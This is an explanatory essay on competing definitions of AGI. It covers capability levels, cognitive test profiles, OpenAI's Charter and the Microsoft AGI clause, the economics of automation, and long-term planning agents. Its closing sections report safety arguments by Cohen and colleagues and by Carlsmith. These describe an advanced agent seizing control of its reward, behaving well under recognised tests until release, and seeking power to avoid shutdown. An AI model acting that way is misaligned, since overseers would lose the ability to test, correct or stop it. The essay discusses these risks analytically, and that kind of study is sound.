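"Levels of AGI" rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 Competent (level 2) at short essays and simple coding, but Emerging (level 1) overall, with mathematics among their weak points. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to the AGI Society. But there is no standard set of tasks for officially deciding whether Astra has reached level 2 overall.

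System B shows why the missing task list matters. If "most tasks" means most of the ten abilities, B passes easily despite its amnesia. But Morris and colleagues also require a general system to be able to learn new tasks, and B forgets whatever it learns. B passes only if learning something for a single day counts.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme allows only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general, and propose five for AI agents. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with making breadth explicit, but points out that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that revisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it. The laboratory's control over revisions is a reasonable worry because it is also trying to build AGI.

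Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability. At the lowest level of AI involvement, a person uses the system as a tool for small parts of a task. At higher levels, the system is a consultant, which does substantial work but only when asked; a collaborator, which works with the person as an equal; an expert, which leads while the person gives guidance; or an agent, which works entirely on its own. The distinction is useful because a hospital might use a highly capable system only as a consultant, for legal or safety reasons. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that these levels describe how people choose to use a system, and so reveal little about its capacity to direct itself. That is true, but Morris and colleagues intended it, since they argue that a definition of AGI should concern what a system could do, whether or not anyone lets it do so.

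### Ten faculties and a profile

In 2026 Google DeepMind published a more detailed account of what to test. In it, Burnell and colleagues divide the mind into ten faculties, drawing on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as test scores. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as knowing how likely one's answer is to be right. Executive functions include planning, switching between tasks and resisting a habitual response when it is wrong. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic eight.

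The list from Burnell and colleagues overlaps heavily with the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, but it puts mathematics under reasoning and problem solving and adds a heading for metacognition. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues still want testers to measure it. Their account of memory includes remembering to do something at the right moment. It also includes forgetting, because a mind that keeps outdated information works less well.

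Testing has three steps. First, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that companies cannot train on them, and an independent party should check them. Next, a large sample of people, representative of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, testers compare the system with the human range for each faculty, which gives a profile instead of a total score. A system that falls below the median person in any faculty has a significant weakness. One that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

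This is the more careful design, but so far it is mainly a plan. The profiles Burnell and colleagues published are of three imaginary systems. They found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, 2026) likewise finds that existing benchmarks largely fail to measure metacognition, lifelong learning and social reasoning. Mineault argues that the brain functions behind these abilities are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so models trained on the products of human behaviour receive little information about them. If that is right, developers may have neglected the same abilities that testers have.

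### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a machine's score on a human test may not mean what it means for a person. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot's arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists design and check their tests on a particular human population, and there is no guarantee that the results carry over to anything else.

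The technical requirement is measurement invariance. Two test-takers with the same underlying ability should have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, person) = P(score | ability, machine)

Personality questionnaires show how the requirement can fail. They usually mix statements such as "I am talkative" with opposites such as "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of the opposites. A program that gives the same answer to every statement therefore gets an average near the middle of the scale, as many people do, even though its answers reveal nothing about its personality.

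Khoja and Hiscott describe a similar problem with intelligence tests, though they draw a more optimistic conclusion. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a reasoning test in which people complete patterns of shapes. In 2025, leading models scored worse than most people when given the problems as images. When given the same problems as text, they scored 15 to 40 points higher, which put them ahead of most people. People see the shapes without effort, so the test measures their reasoning, but it seems to have also measured those models' ability to interpret images.

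A test score is also less informative about a machine than about a person. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker. Across four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four reasoning-era models released from September 2024. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the earlier figure is probably inflated because each new model tended to beat the previous ones at everything. But if models are becoming more specialised, a high mathematics score is weaker evidence of good judgement in a machine than in a person.

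The usual reply is that the definition concerns what a system can do, whether or not it does so in a human way. This works well for some tests. Someone who wants a system to remember an address can give it one and ask for it later, without any theory of the human mind. The reply is weaker for a puzzle that nobody needs solved, because solving it matters only as a sign of some wider ability. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both the definition and the paper by Sühr and colleagues. The two positions are compatible as long as testers read the scores as a list of things the system can do, not as a measurement of a human-like mind.

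### Which people to compare with

People vary so much that "human level" can mean very different things. A system that translates Finnish into English about as well as an average student of Finnish is extraordinary compared with all adults, because hardly any of them can do it at all. It is mediocre compared with skilled adults, the comparison group Morris and colleagues propose.

Requiring many abilities at once raises the standard considerably. If the ten faculties in the DeepMind framework were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. They are related, so the true share must be higher. It would be about one in eleven if scores were bell-shaped and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5. On those assumptions, about ten people in eleven fall below the median in at least one faculty, which Burnell and colleagues would call a significant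 weakness in a machine.

It may be reasonable to hold a machine to a standard that many people would fail. People can choose work that suits them and rely on colleagues to make up for their weaknesses, but a machine meant to do whatever any person can do cannot. Also, a person who is below the median in some ability usually still has it to some degree, whereas GPT-5 lacks long-term memory storage. A fair test would probably require a minimum level in every faculty and good performance in most, which is roughly what employers expect of people.

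### Tools and notes

AI systems can often work around abilities they lack, using what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". Developers make up for missing long-term memory by feeding the model a very long record of past events, and for unreliable recall by letting it search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues regard both as masking a weakness. Long records take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and become impractical for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. A search engine can find published facts, but it does not help the system learn from its own private experience.

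People also use diaries and search engines, and an accountant is not considered less competent for keeping a file on each client. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a system together with its tools, and would give the human sample the same tools. But they note that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory for history.

The two approaches serve employers, who want to know whether the substitute works, and researchers, who want to know what is missing. Even for an employer, notes have a weakness, because whoever writes them must decide in advance what will matter. GPT-6 Astra lost many points on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its own notes, even though those games last minutes. Over months of work, a person often remembers a detail that seemed unimportant at the time, which a system relying on notes would have lost.

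### Physical skill

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the body. This matches how people judge one another, since losing the use of their hands doesn't make someone less intelligent. Morris and colleagues also hold that AGI does not require physical skill, though they think such skill makes a system more general. Burnell and colleagues list control of a body or robot as a form of generation, but they do not cover touch or smell in detail.

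The exclusion is harder to defend if a mind needs a body to understand the physical world. Morris and colleagues accept that this might be true for some mental tasks. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible, a skill infants learn partly by handling things. The objection is much weaker if models can learn this skill from video alone, and if they can't, the mental tests should reveal the gap anyway.

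Because the definition leaves out the body, a system could score 100 and still be unable to fix a leaking pipe or lift a patient. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also reject profit as a measure of AGI, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

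## AGI as the ability to do most paid work

OpenAI defines AGI by which jobs machines could take over, a question that Hendrycks and colleagues kept separate from their definition. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

This definition is appealing because employers already judge every day whether work is good enough to pay for, and they don't need a theory of the mind to do it. Many people also care about AGI mainly because of what it might do to their jobs. But the Charter doesn't specify which work counts, which people to compare the system with, or what the pass mark is, so readers have to interpret almost every phrase themselves.

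### What the phrases leave open

Business Standard splits the definition into breadth and autonomy. The system must be capable across different kinds of work and do that work without a person directing every action. A system that drafts excellent contracts, but only when a lawyer asks for each clause, is capable but not autonomous. It is unclear how independently a system must work to count as "highly" autonomous. Few employees work without supervision, so a sensible standard might be that the system needs no more supervision than a competent person in the same job.

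Gubrud wrote of a general replacement for the brain, but OpenAI's plural "systems" could describe a large collection of narrow programs (one for reading X-rays, another for tax returns, and so on) that could in principle cover most paid work without any of them being general. OpenAI presumably did not mean that.

"Outperform" is stricter than "match". Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing most such tasks "as well or better than a human", but under the Charter's own wording a system exactly as good as the people it replaced would not qualify. The Charter also does not mention price. If a system prepared accounts slightly better than an accountant who charges $500, but used $5,000 of computing power to do it, it would outperform the accountant but no client would choose it. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), a paper on political economy, separates the share of tasks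 that AGI could do from the share that firms hand over after considering costs and other obstacles. The Charter's wording seems closer to the share AGI could do, which may be much larger.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked "Which humans?" in Information Age about another OpenAI description, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The question applies equally to the Charter. For paid work, the natural comparison is the person who would otherwise do the job, who is usually far better at it than the general public but some way short of the best in the profession. Morris and colleagues put the Charter's definition near the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which is above the skill level most employers can hire.

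Johnson also objects to "economically valuable". What earns money depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the phrase contains a value judgement, which she thinks favours productivity over things like care and responsibility. By this standard, a nursery worker does economically valuable work, but someone who looks after their own children in the same way does not. Johnson is right that this is a strange basis for a definition of intelligence. It is more defensible as a definition of when AI changes the economy, which is closer to OpenAI's concern in the Charter.

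It is also unclear whether the definition covers physical work, which makes up a large part of what people do for a living. The Charter does not exclude it, but Fortune's paraphrase refers to "cognitive tasks", which would leave it out.

### One system, several verdicts

An imaginary town of 1,000 workers shows how much depends on these choices. A new AI system can outperform the town's workers during the following shares of their working time:

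| Occupation | Workers | Yearly wage | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 200 | $40,000 | 100% |
| Lawyers, engineers and other professionals | 250 | $100,000 | 80% |
| Managers | 100 | $120,000 | 50% |
| Carers, cleaners and builders | 450 | $40,000 | 5% |

Whether the system outperforms people at "most" of the town's work depends on what one counts:

| What "most" counts | Result | More than half? |
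|---|---|---|
| Working time | 47% | No |
| Wages paid for that time | 55% | Yes |
| Whole jobs | 20% | No |
| Working time, desk jobs only | 82% | Yes |
| Whole jobs, desk jobs only | 36% | No |

Counting individual tasks would be even worse, because the answer would depend on whether the tester treats "prepare the contract" as one task or twenty.

Weighting by wages seems closest to the words "economically valuable", but it has the odd consequence that a system can stop being AGI without losing any ability. Suppose competition from the system lowers the professionals' wages to $40,000. The share of wages it covers then drops from 55% to 48%, and it no longer counts as AGI.

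The list of work also needs a date. Machines now do most of the farm work that once occupied most people, but nobody considers those machines AGI. If the tester uses a fixed list, such as all the work people did in 2018, a system might pass while most people earn a living from work that did not exist then. If the tester updates the list every year, the system may never pass, because people will keep moving into work it does badly. The best solution is probably to require that the system can also take up new kinds of work as they appear, which depends on the ability to learn that Goertzel and Chollet emphasised.

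### Nilsson's test and the drop-in remote worker

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, had proposed a similar standard in *AI Magazine* in 2005. He wanted to replace Turing's conversation test with an "employment test", in which machines must do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include computer programmer, receptionist, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so the test covers physical work too.

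*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, ranks the employment test as more demanding than both the coffee test and a test of Goertzel's. In Goertzel's test, a robot has to enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and get its degree.

Nilsson's test is better than the Charter's definition in most of the ways they differ. It gives a fraction instead of a yes or no, so the town's system would score 20%. It counts jobs, which avoids the problem of dividing work into tasks. It requires acceptable work, which is what employers require of people. Nilsson also argued for general-purpose machines that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, so a collection of narrow programs would not have satisfied him. But physical jobs may keep the score low for years after a system has mastered all desk work.

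The "drop-in remote worker" is a more recent standard that avoids this drawback. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase in 2024. It means an AI agent that a company can take on much as it would hire someone who works from home. The agent gets an account, reads the company's files, joins its conversations and works on projects for weeks, without colleagues having to reorganise their work around it. The standard excludes physical work but is demanding in other respects. The accounts clerk in the previous section, which forgot every instruction overnight, could do well on a list of separate tasks, but no firm could use it as a drop-in worker.

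### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this and later statements in chronological order. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover the resulting system.

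The Charter's wording is a poor basis for a contract, and the companies reportedly added a figure. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to a summary of that report in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement described AGI in words close to the Charter's, but also required that the systems be able to generate the maximum returns due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This figure rests on The Information's account, as the companies' own announcements do not give it.

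A profit threshold is much easier to check than a claim about most human work, but it measures something else. One very popular narrow product could reach it, while a system that could do every job might not if competition from similar systems drove prices down. The threshold makes more sense as a protection for investors, because it would have prevented OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before its technology could repay its backers. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

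Fortune reported that the arrangement still caused tension and that Microsoft was said to fear OpenAI would declare AGI too early. On 28 October 2025 the companies announced new terms requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2025). The announcement did not name the panel's members or state their criteria.

By then only some of the terms between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. But OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service would end with AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to resist. The Decoder noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,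 had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier.

The companies said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition had not changed. It ceased to matter two months later, under terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Quartz (2026) reported that a source had told CNBC the rate remains 20%. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and OpenAI later confirmed this. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Siegler quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or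 spiritual concept".

Two companies with billions of dollars at stake thus chose calendar dates over any definition of AGI. The Charter still contains the 2018 wording, although the new principles Altman published in April give AGI less prominence, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* criticizes OpenAI for welcoming the "AGI era" in September without showing that Astra met the Charter's definition, and for leaving its own test of economically valuable tasks out of the launch material. That omission does not show that Astra would have done badly, but it makes Brockman's statement hard to check against the Charter.

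In its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the trigger had been met.

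### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists have studied a more precise version of the Charter's question by asking what happens to wages and output as machines do a growing share of work. They usually model an occupation as a bundle of tasks, as *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) does, and assign each task to either labour or capital, which includes machines and software.

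*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes two effects on wages when a machine takes over a task. Suppose software starts entering receipts for bookkeepers. Bookkeepers then have to compete for the work that is left, which pushes their pay down. Economists call this the displacement effect. But bookkeeping also becomes cheaper, so more small firms buy it, which raises demand for the bookkeepers' remaining work, such as advising clients. This is the productivity effect.

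The effect of AI on wages can depend on whether it complements workers or substitutes for them. A second oven complements a baker because it makes the baker's time more valuable, while a machine that bakes without a baker is a substitute. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* models both cases. Output per worker rises in either case, but wages rise only if AI and labour are complements, and they fall if the two are perfect substitutes. The calibrated version assumes that they are complements, so wages rise while a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital.

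Rising wages and a falling share for workers may sound contradictory, but the arithmetic is simple. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income:

- With output of $100,000 per worker and a labour share of 60%, the average wage is $60,000.
- With output of $150,000 and a share of 50%, it is $75,000.
- With output of $500,000 and a share of 10%, it is $50,000.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation would raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share of income. They also prove that wages peak at a certain labour share, below which more automation makes workers poorer. Their evidence comes from decades when machines took over some tasks and left many others to people, so it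 is reassuring about partial automation but much less informative about a system that can do everything.

Tasks can also be complements or substitutes for one another. A flight needs both a pilot and a mechanic, and extra mechanics can't make up for a missing pilot. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. In its model, when tasks are strongly complementary, workers crowd into fewer and fewer of them, the productivity and displacement effects eventually cancel out exactly, and wages stagnate. When one task can easily make up for another, automation may stop before it reaches every task, and wages keep growing. Economists who agree on how fast AI is improving can therefore still disagree about wages, because they make different assumptions about how easily one task can substitute for another.

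### The bottleneck sum

Suppose an insurance assessor spends ten hours on each claim, nine on paperwork and one visiting the damaged house. If an AI system takes over all the paperwork, the assessor can finish ten claims in the time one used to take. Further improvements in the system's paperwork cannot raise output any more, because each claim still takes an hour of the assessor's time.

In general, if machines take over a share s of the working time and a person still does the rest at the old speed, output per worker can rise by at most:

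1 / (1 − s)

Automating half of the working time can at most double output. If a person has to check the machine's work, and checking takes a fraction c of the time the work used to take, the limit becomes 1 / (1 − s + s × c), where s is the share of time automated. The table shows the limit with no checking and with checking that takes a tenth of the original time.

| Share of working time automated | Greatest rise with no checking | Greatest rise with checking |
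|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | No limit from human time | 10 times |

The last few percent matter most. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the limit on output from 10 to 100 times the original level. At 100% the limit disappears, because output then depends on the number of machines, not human time. But if a person must check everything the system does, that person's speed still limits output.

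Under the Charter's definition, a system that took over 51% of all working time would count as AGI on an ordinary reading of "most", but by this arithmetic it would only about double output per worker. That would be an enormous gain, comparable to several decades of ordinary growth. But a system would have to do nearly all work before people no longer needed to work.

By this calculation, a person is still needed, but not every job is safe. If the number of claims stays the same, the insurer needs only one assessor for every ten it used to employ. The other nine keep their jobs only if lower costs greatly increase demand, which is unlikely in insurance but may be more likely for software or legal advice.

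The calculation also assumes that the steps in the work stay the same. The insurer might replace the house visit with photographs from the customer, which would remove the bottleneck even if no machine could visit houses. A new bottleneck could then appear, for example if customers take weeks to reply.

### Why automating everything is different

When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories, and later from factories to shops, offices and hospitals, because the machines were good only at particular tasks. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* notes that earlier waves of automation either left large areas of human work intact or created new ones for displaced workers. A system that could do all kinds of work could do the new jobs too, unless people specifically wanted a human being, as they might for a priest or a footballer.

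Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which implies that people can find work even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine can draft 100 reports or settle 10 complaints in an hour, while a person can draft one report or settle five complaints. Settling a complaint takes the machine as long as drafting ten reports, but it takes the person only as long as drafting a fifth of a report. As long as the firm has more work than its machines can do, it does best to use the machines for reports and the person for complaints.

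The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee a good wage. The person settles as many complaints in an hour as the machine would in half an hour, so the firm will never pay the person more per hour than the price of half a machine-hour. If a machine-hour costs $40, the limit is $20. If it costs $1, the limit is 50 cents, which is too little to live on. The limit depends on how scarce machine time is, which depends on how much else the machines could be doing.

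### Models of partial and full automation

The lowest well-known forecast of AI's economic effect assumes that AI takes over very few tasks. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most about 0.66% over ten years. He took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Average cost savings of about 14% on those tasks give the 0.66% gain. If AI took over half of all tasks with the same savings, the gain would be about 7%. The estimate is reasonable if its inputs are right, but the inputs describe firms and models of the early 2020s, and Acemoglu did not intend the calculation for a system that can do most work.

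Other economists start by assuming AGI and study its effects. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys this work, including a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who found that wages could rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of complexity. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can start to fall before then if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many workers competing for the remaining tasks. The model helps show where economists disagree, but its outcome depends on how complex human work can get, which no one knows.

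Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes full substitution from the start. In this paper AGI means that computing power, or compute, can do all economically valuable work, a much stronger condition than "most". The slides by Restrepo express it as a formula for the amount done of each kind of work, ω (the Greek letter omega):

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

L is the amount of human labour used in the work, and Q is the amount of compute. α is the compute needed to do as much as one unit of human labour. The two terms are added together, so enough compute can replace people entirely at any kind of work. Total output depends on all the X values, and doubling every X doubles total output.

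Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As compute grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages settle at the value of the compute it would take to reproduce what a person does, which is the machine-hour limit from the complaints example. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, even if wages do not fall. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to do the work of the whole human population. When the economy has 100 units, people contribute half of its output. At 900 units they contribute a tenth, and at 99,900 a thousandth.

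Restrepo suggests that much of today's work "may never be automated" because compute may go to more important work instead (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Restrepo writes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", but that in the AGI economy hardly anyone would notice (reproduced in the newsletter Faster, Please!). Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to the paper, commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes a rigorous discussion possible. The predictions depend on the premise that compute can do every kind of bottleneck work. If even one kind still needed people, growth would depend on people again.

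Some models go further and allow explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Ordinarily, adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because somebody has to operate them. That limit disappears if machines can fully replace workers. Suppose each unit of capital produces 0.3 units of output a year, the economy reinvests 30% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.3 × 30% − 5% = 4% a year, with no extra workers. If better technology doubles the output of each unit to 0.6, growth rises to 13%. Explosive growth could follow if the machines also did the research, since more machines would then improve technology, and better technology would raise the output available to build more machines.

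Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that the result depends on how easily one task can substitute for another and on how new ideas come about. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, a 2026 paper by Davidson finds that automating AI research leads to explosive growth only under demanding conditions, and another by Jones contrasts an explosive future with one that bottlenecks hold back. Research can have its own bottlenecks. If a project takes ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for a physical experiment, unlimited AI would cut it from twelve months to two, a sixfold gain. Improving the AI's thinking would not increase that gain unless someone also found a way to run the experiment faster or do without it.

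## Agents that plan over long periods

A firm that wants a machine to run a factory needs one that can pursue a goal for months. Some AI safety researchers think this ability matters more than how many kinds of work a system can do, so they define the systems that concern them by how they plan. A system that could answer expert questions in every field but did nothing between questions would be fairly easy to control, while a narrower one that kept working towards a distant goal, and changed its plans when people got in the way, might be hard to stop.

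### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in the journal Science, defines a long-term planning agent as a system designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. The article's five authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author with Peter Norvig of the most popular introductory textbook on AI.

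Cohen and colleagues' main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards which actions to take. They argue that if people can withhold its reward, a sufficiently advanced agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over the reward when it gets the opportunity. The incentive comes from having a goal that people can block, and the agent need not be hostile to them.

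They also think testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers would have to give it a real chance to escape, and it might succeed. Testers could use a simulation instead, but an agent that recognised it would have a reason to behave well until its release. Michael Cohen, the lead author, said on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that years of research could show such tests working on the most advanced agents, and that all of it would be irrelevant to the first agents able to recognise the tests.

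Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them. On the podcast, Cohen suggested using training computation as a rough proxy for capability and exempting systems that purely imitate people. Cohen accepted that the rule would also stop some harmless systems, and said that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent". *Position* (2025), another paper on regulating AI agents, proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously. That seems closer to the source of the danger, but it is harder to check before a system exists.

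The definition does not mention breadth, so a program that only plans railway maintenance over thirty years would meet it, though nobody needs to fear that program. The words "sufficiently capable" exclude such cases, and Cohen is mainly concerned with agents that can escape human control. The ability this takes may depend on how well people have protected themselves. Conversely, a system could score very highly on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues without being a long-term planning agent, because planning is worth one point in a hundred.

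### Three properties of a dangerous system

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, describes the system to worry about by three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
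- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to represent what it would gain by having power over people.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, is an agentic planner but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the game. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model an agentic planner, because the model did not produce the plan to reach an objective of its own. A strategically aware planner could predict roughly as well as a person what would happen if somebody tried to switch it off, and it would use that prediction when it planned.

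Carlsmith deliberately did not require AGI. A system that was superb at hacking and poor at everything else could be dangerous, and a group of smaller systems working together could have all three properties. Carlsmith preferred a stricter threshold, close to the definitions based on paid work, of machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. The argument does not need that threshold but is stronger with it.

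### Agency as a matter of degree

Both of these definitions draw at least a rough line between agents and other systems. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) instead lists four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination: the extent to which it can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), affects the world with no person in between (directness of impact), behaves as if it had a measurable objective (goal-directedness), and makes decisions that depend on one another, or on predictions, over a long period (long-term planning).

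A student who writes a literature review with a search engine must choose the queries, read the papers and follow up the references. A more agentic system would take the topic and return the review, and the student would no longer decide which papers were relevant. Agency in this sense differs from working unattended. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say they have no agency because they repeat a fixed process and affect only the product in front of them.

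A narrow system can have a good deal of all four characteristics, so a system can become more agentic without becoming more general. For example, social media companies have used reinforcement learning to choose what to show people, with long-term engagement as the goal. Such a system can raise its score by changing what its users like instead of finding what they already like. AGI as most people define it would probably have all four characteristics to a high degree. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which documents deployed agents, uses the same list and gives a practical reason for it. A chatbot usually does harm only when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

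### Discounting and the effective horizon

Reinforcement learning gives "long" an exact meaning. Designers usually choose a discount factor, γ (the Greek letter gamma), between 0 and 1, and multiply each future reward by it once for every step until the reward arrives. The agent then tries to maximise:

r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + γ³ × r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now and r₃ is the reward three steps from now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds only about 0.35 to the total.

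With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 / (1 − γ). An agent that counted that many steps in full and ignored everything later would get the same total, so researchers call this number the effective horizon. A factor of 0.99 gives about 100 steps and a factor of 0.999 about 1,000. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less the further away they are. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. The time the horizon covers depends on the length of a step, since 100 one-second steps last less than two minutes and 100 daily steps last more than three months.

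A small difference in the discount factor can change what the agent does. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step, but can choose to get nothing for 50 steps while it gathers resources that will let it get 2 per step from then on.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Total if it carries on | Total if it gathers resources first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 50 | 36 |
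| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 121 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,902 |

The two agents with shorter horizons carry on as they are, and the two with longer horizons pursue the resources, though they have no built-in preference for them. All four agents have the same reward and the same options, and differ only in how much weight they give the future.

Today's leading agents are harder to describe this way. Developers may use a discount factor in training, but an agent built on a language model picks its next action by generating text, so observers have to infer its planning horizon from what it does.

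### Planning ahead and working for a long time

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its choices. *Agent Design Space*, a section of a textbook, calls an agent that looks only one step ahead greedy or myopic. The planning horizon is separate from how long the agent works. For example, a program that restarts a server whenever it fails can run for years with hardly any planning, while a person choosing a pension can plan decades ahead in an afternoon.

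METR's time horizon, a widely quoted figure for AI progress, measures how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. An agent might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours, and it might do so without looking far ahead if each step makes the next one obvious.

Long tasks often require planning. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) contrasts writing a single function, a small piece of a program, with writing a whole codebase whose functions must work together. It distinguishes static planning, or making a plan at the start, from dynamic planning, or revising the plan as new information arrives. An agent that is good only at static planning will do well on tasks that go roughly as expected and badly on the rest, which probably include most important research.

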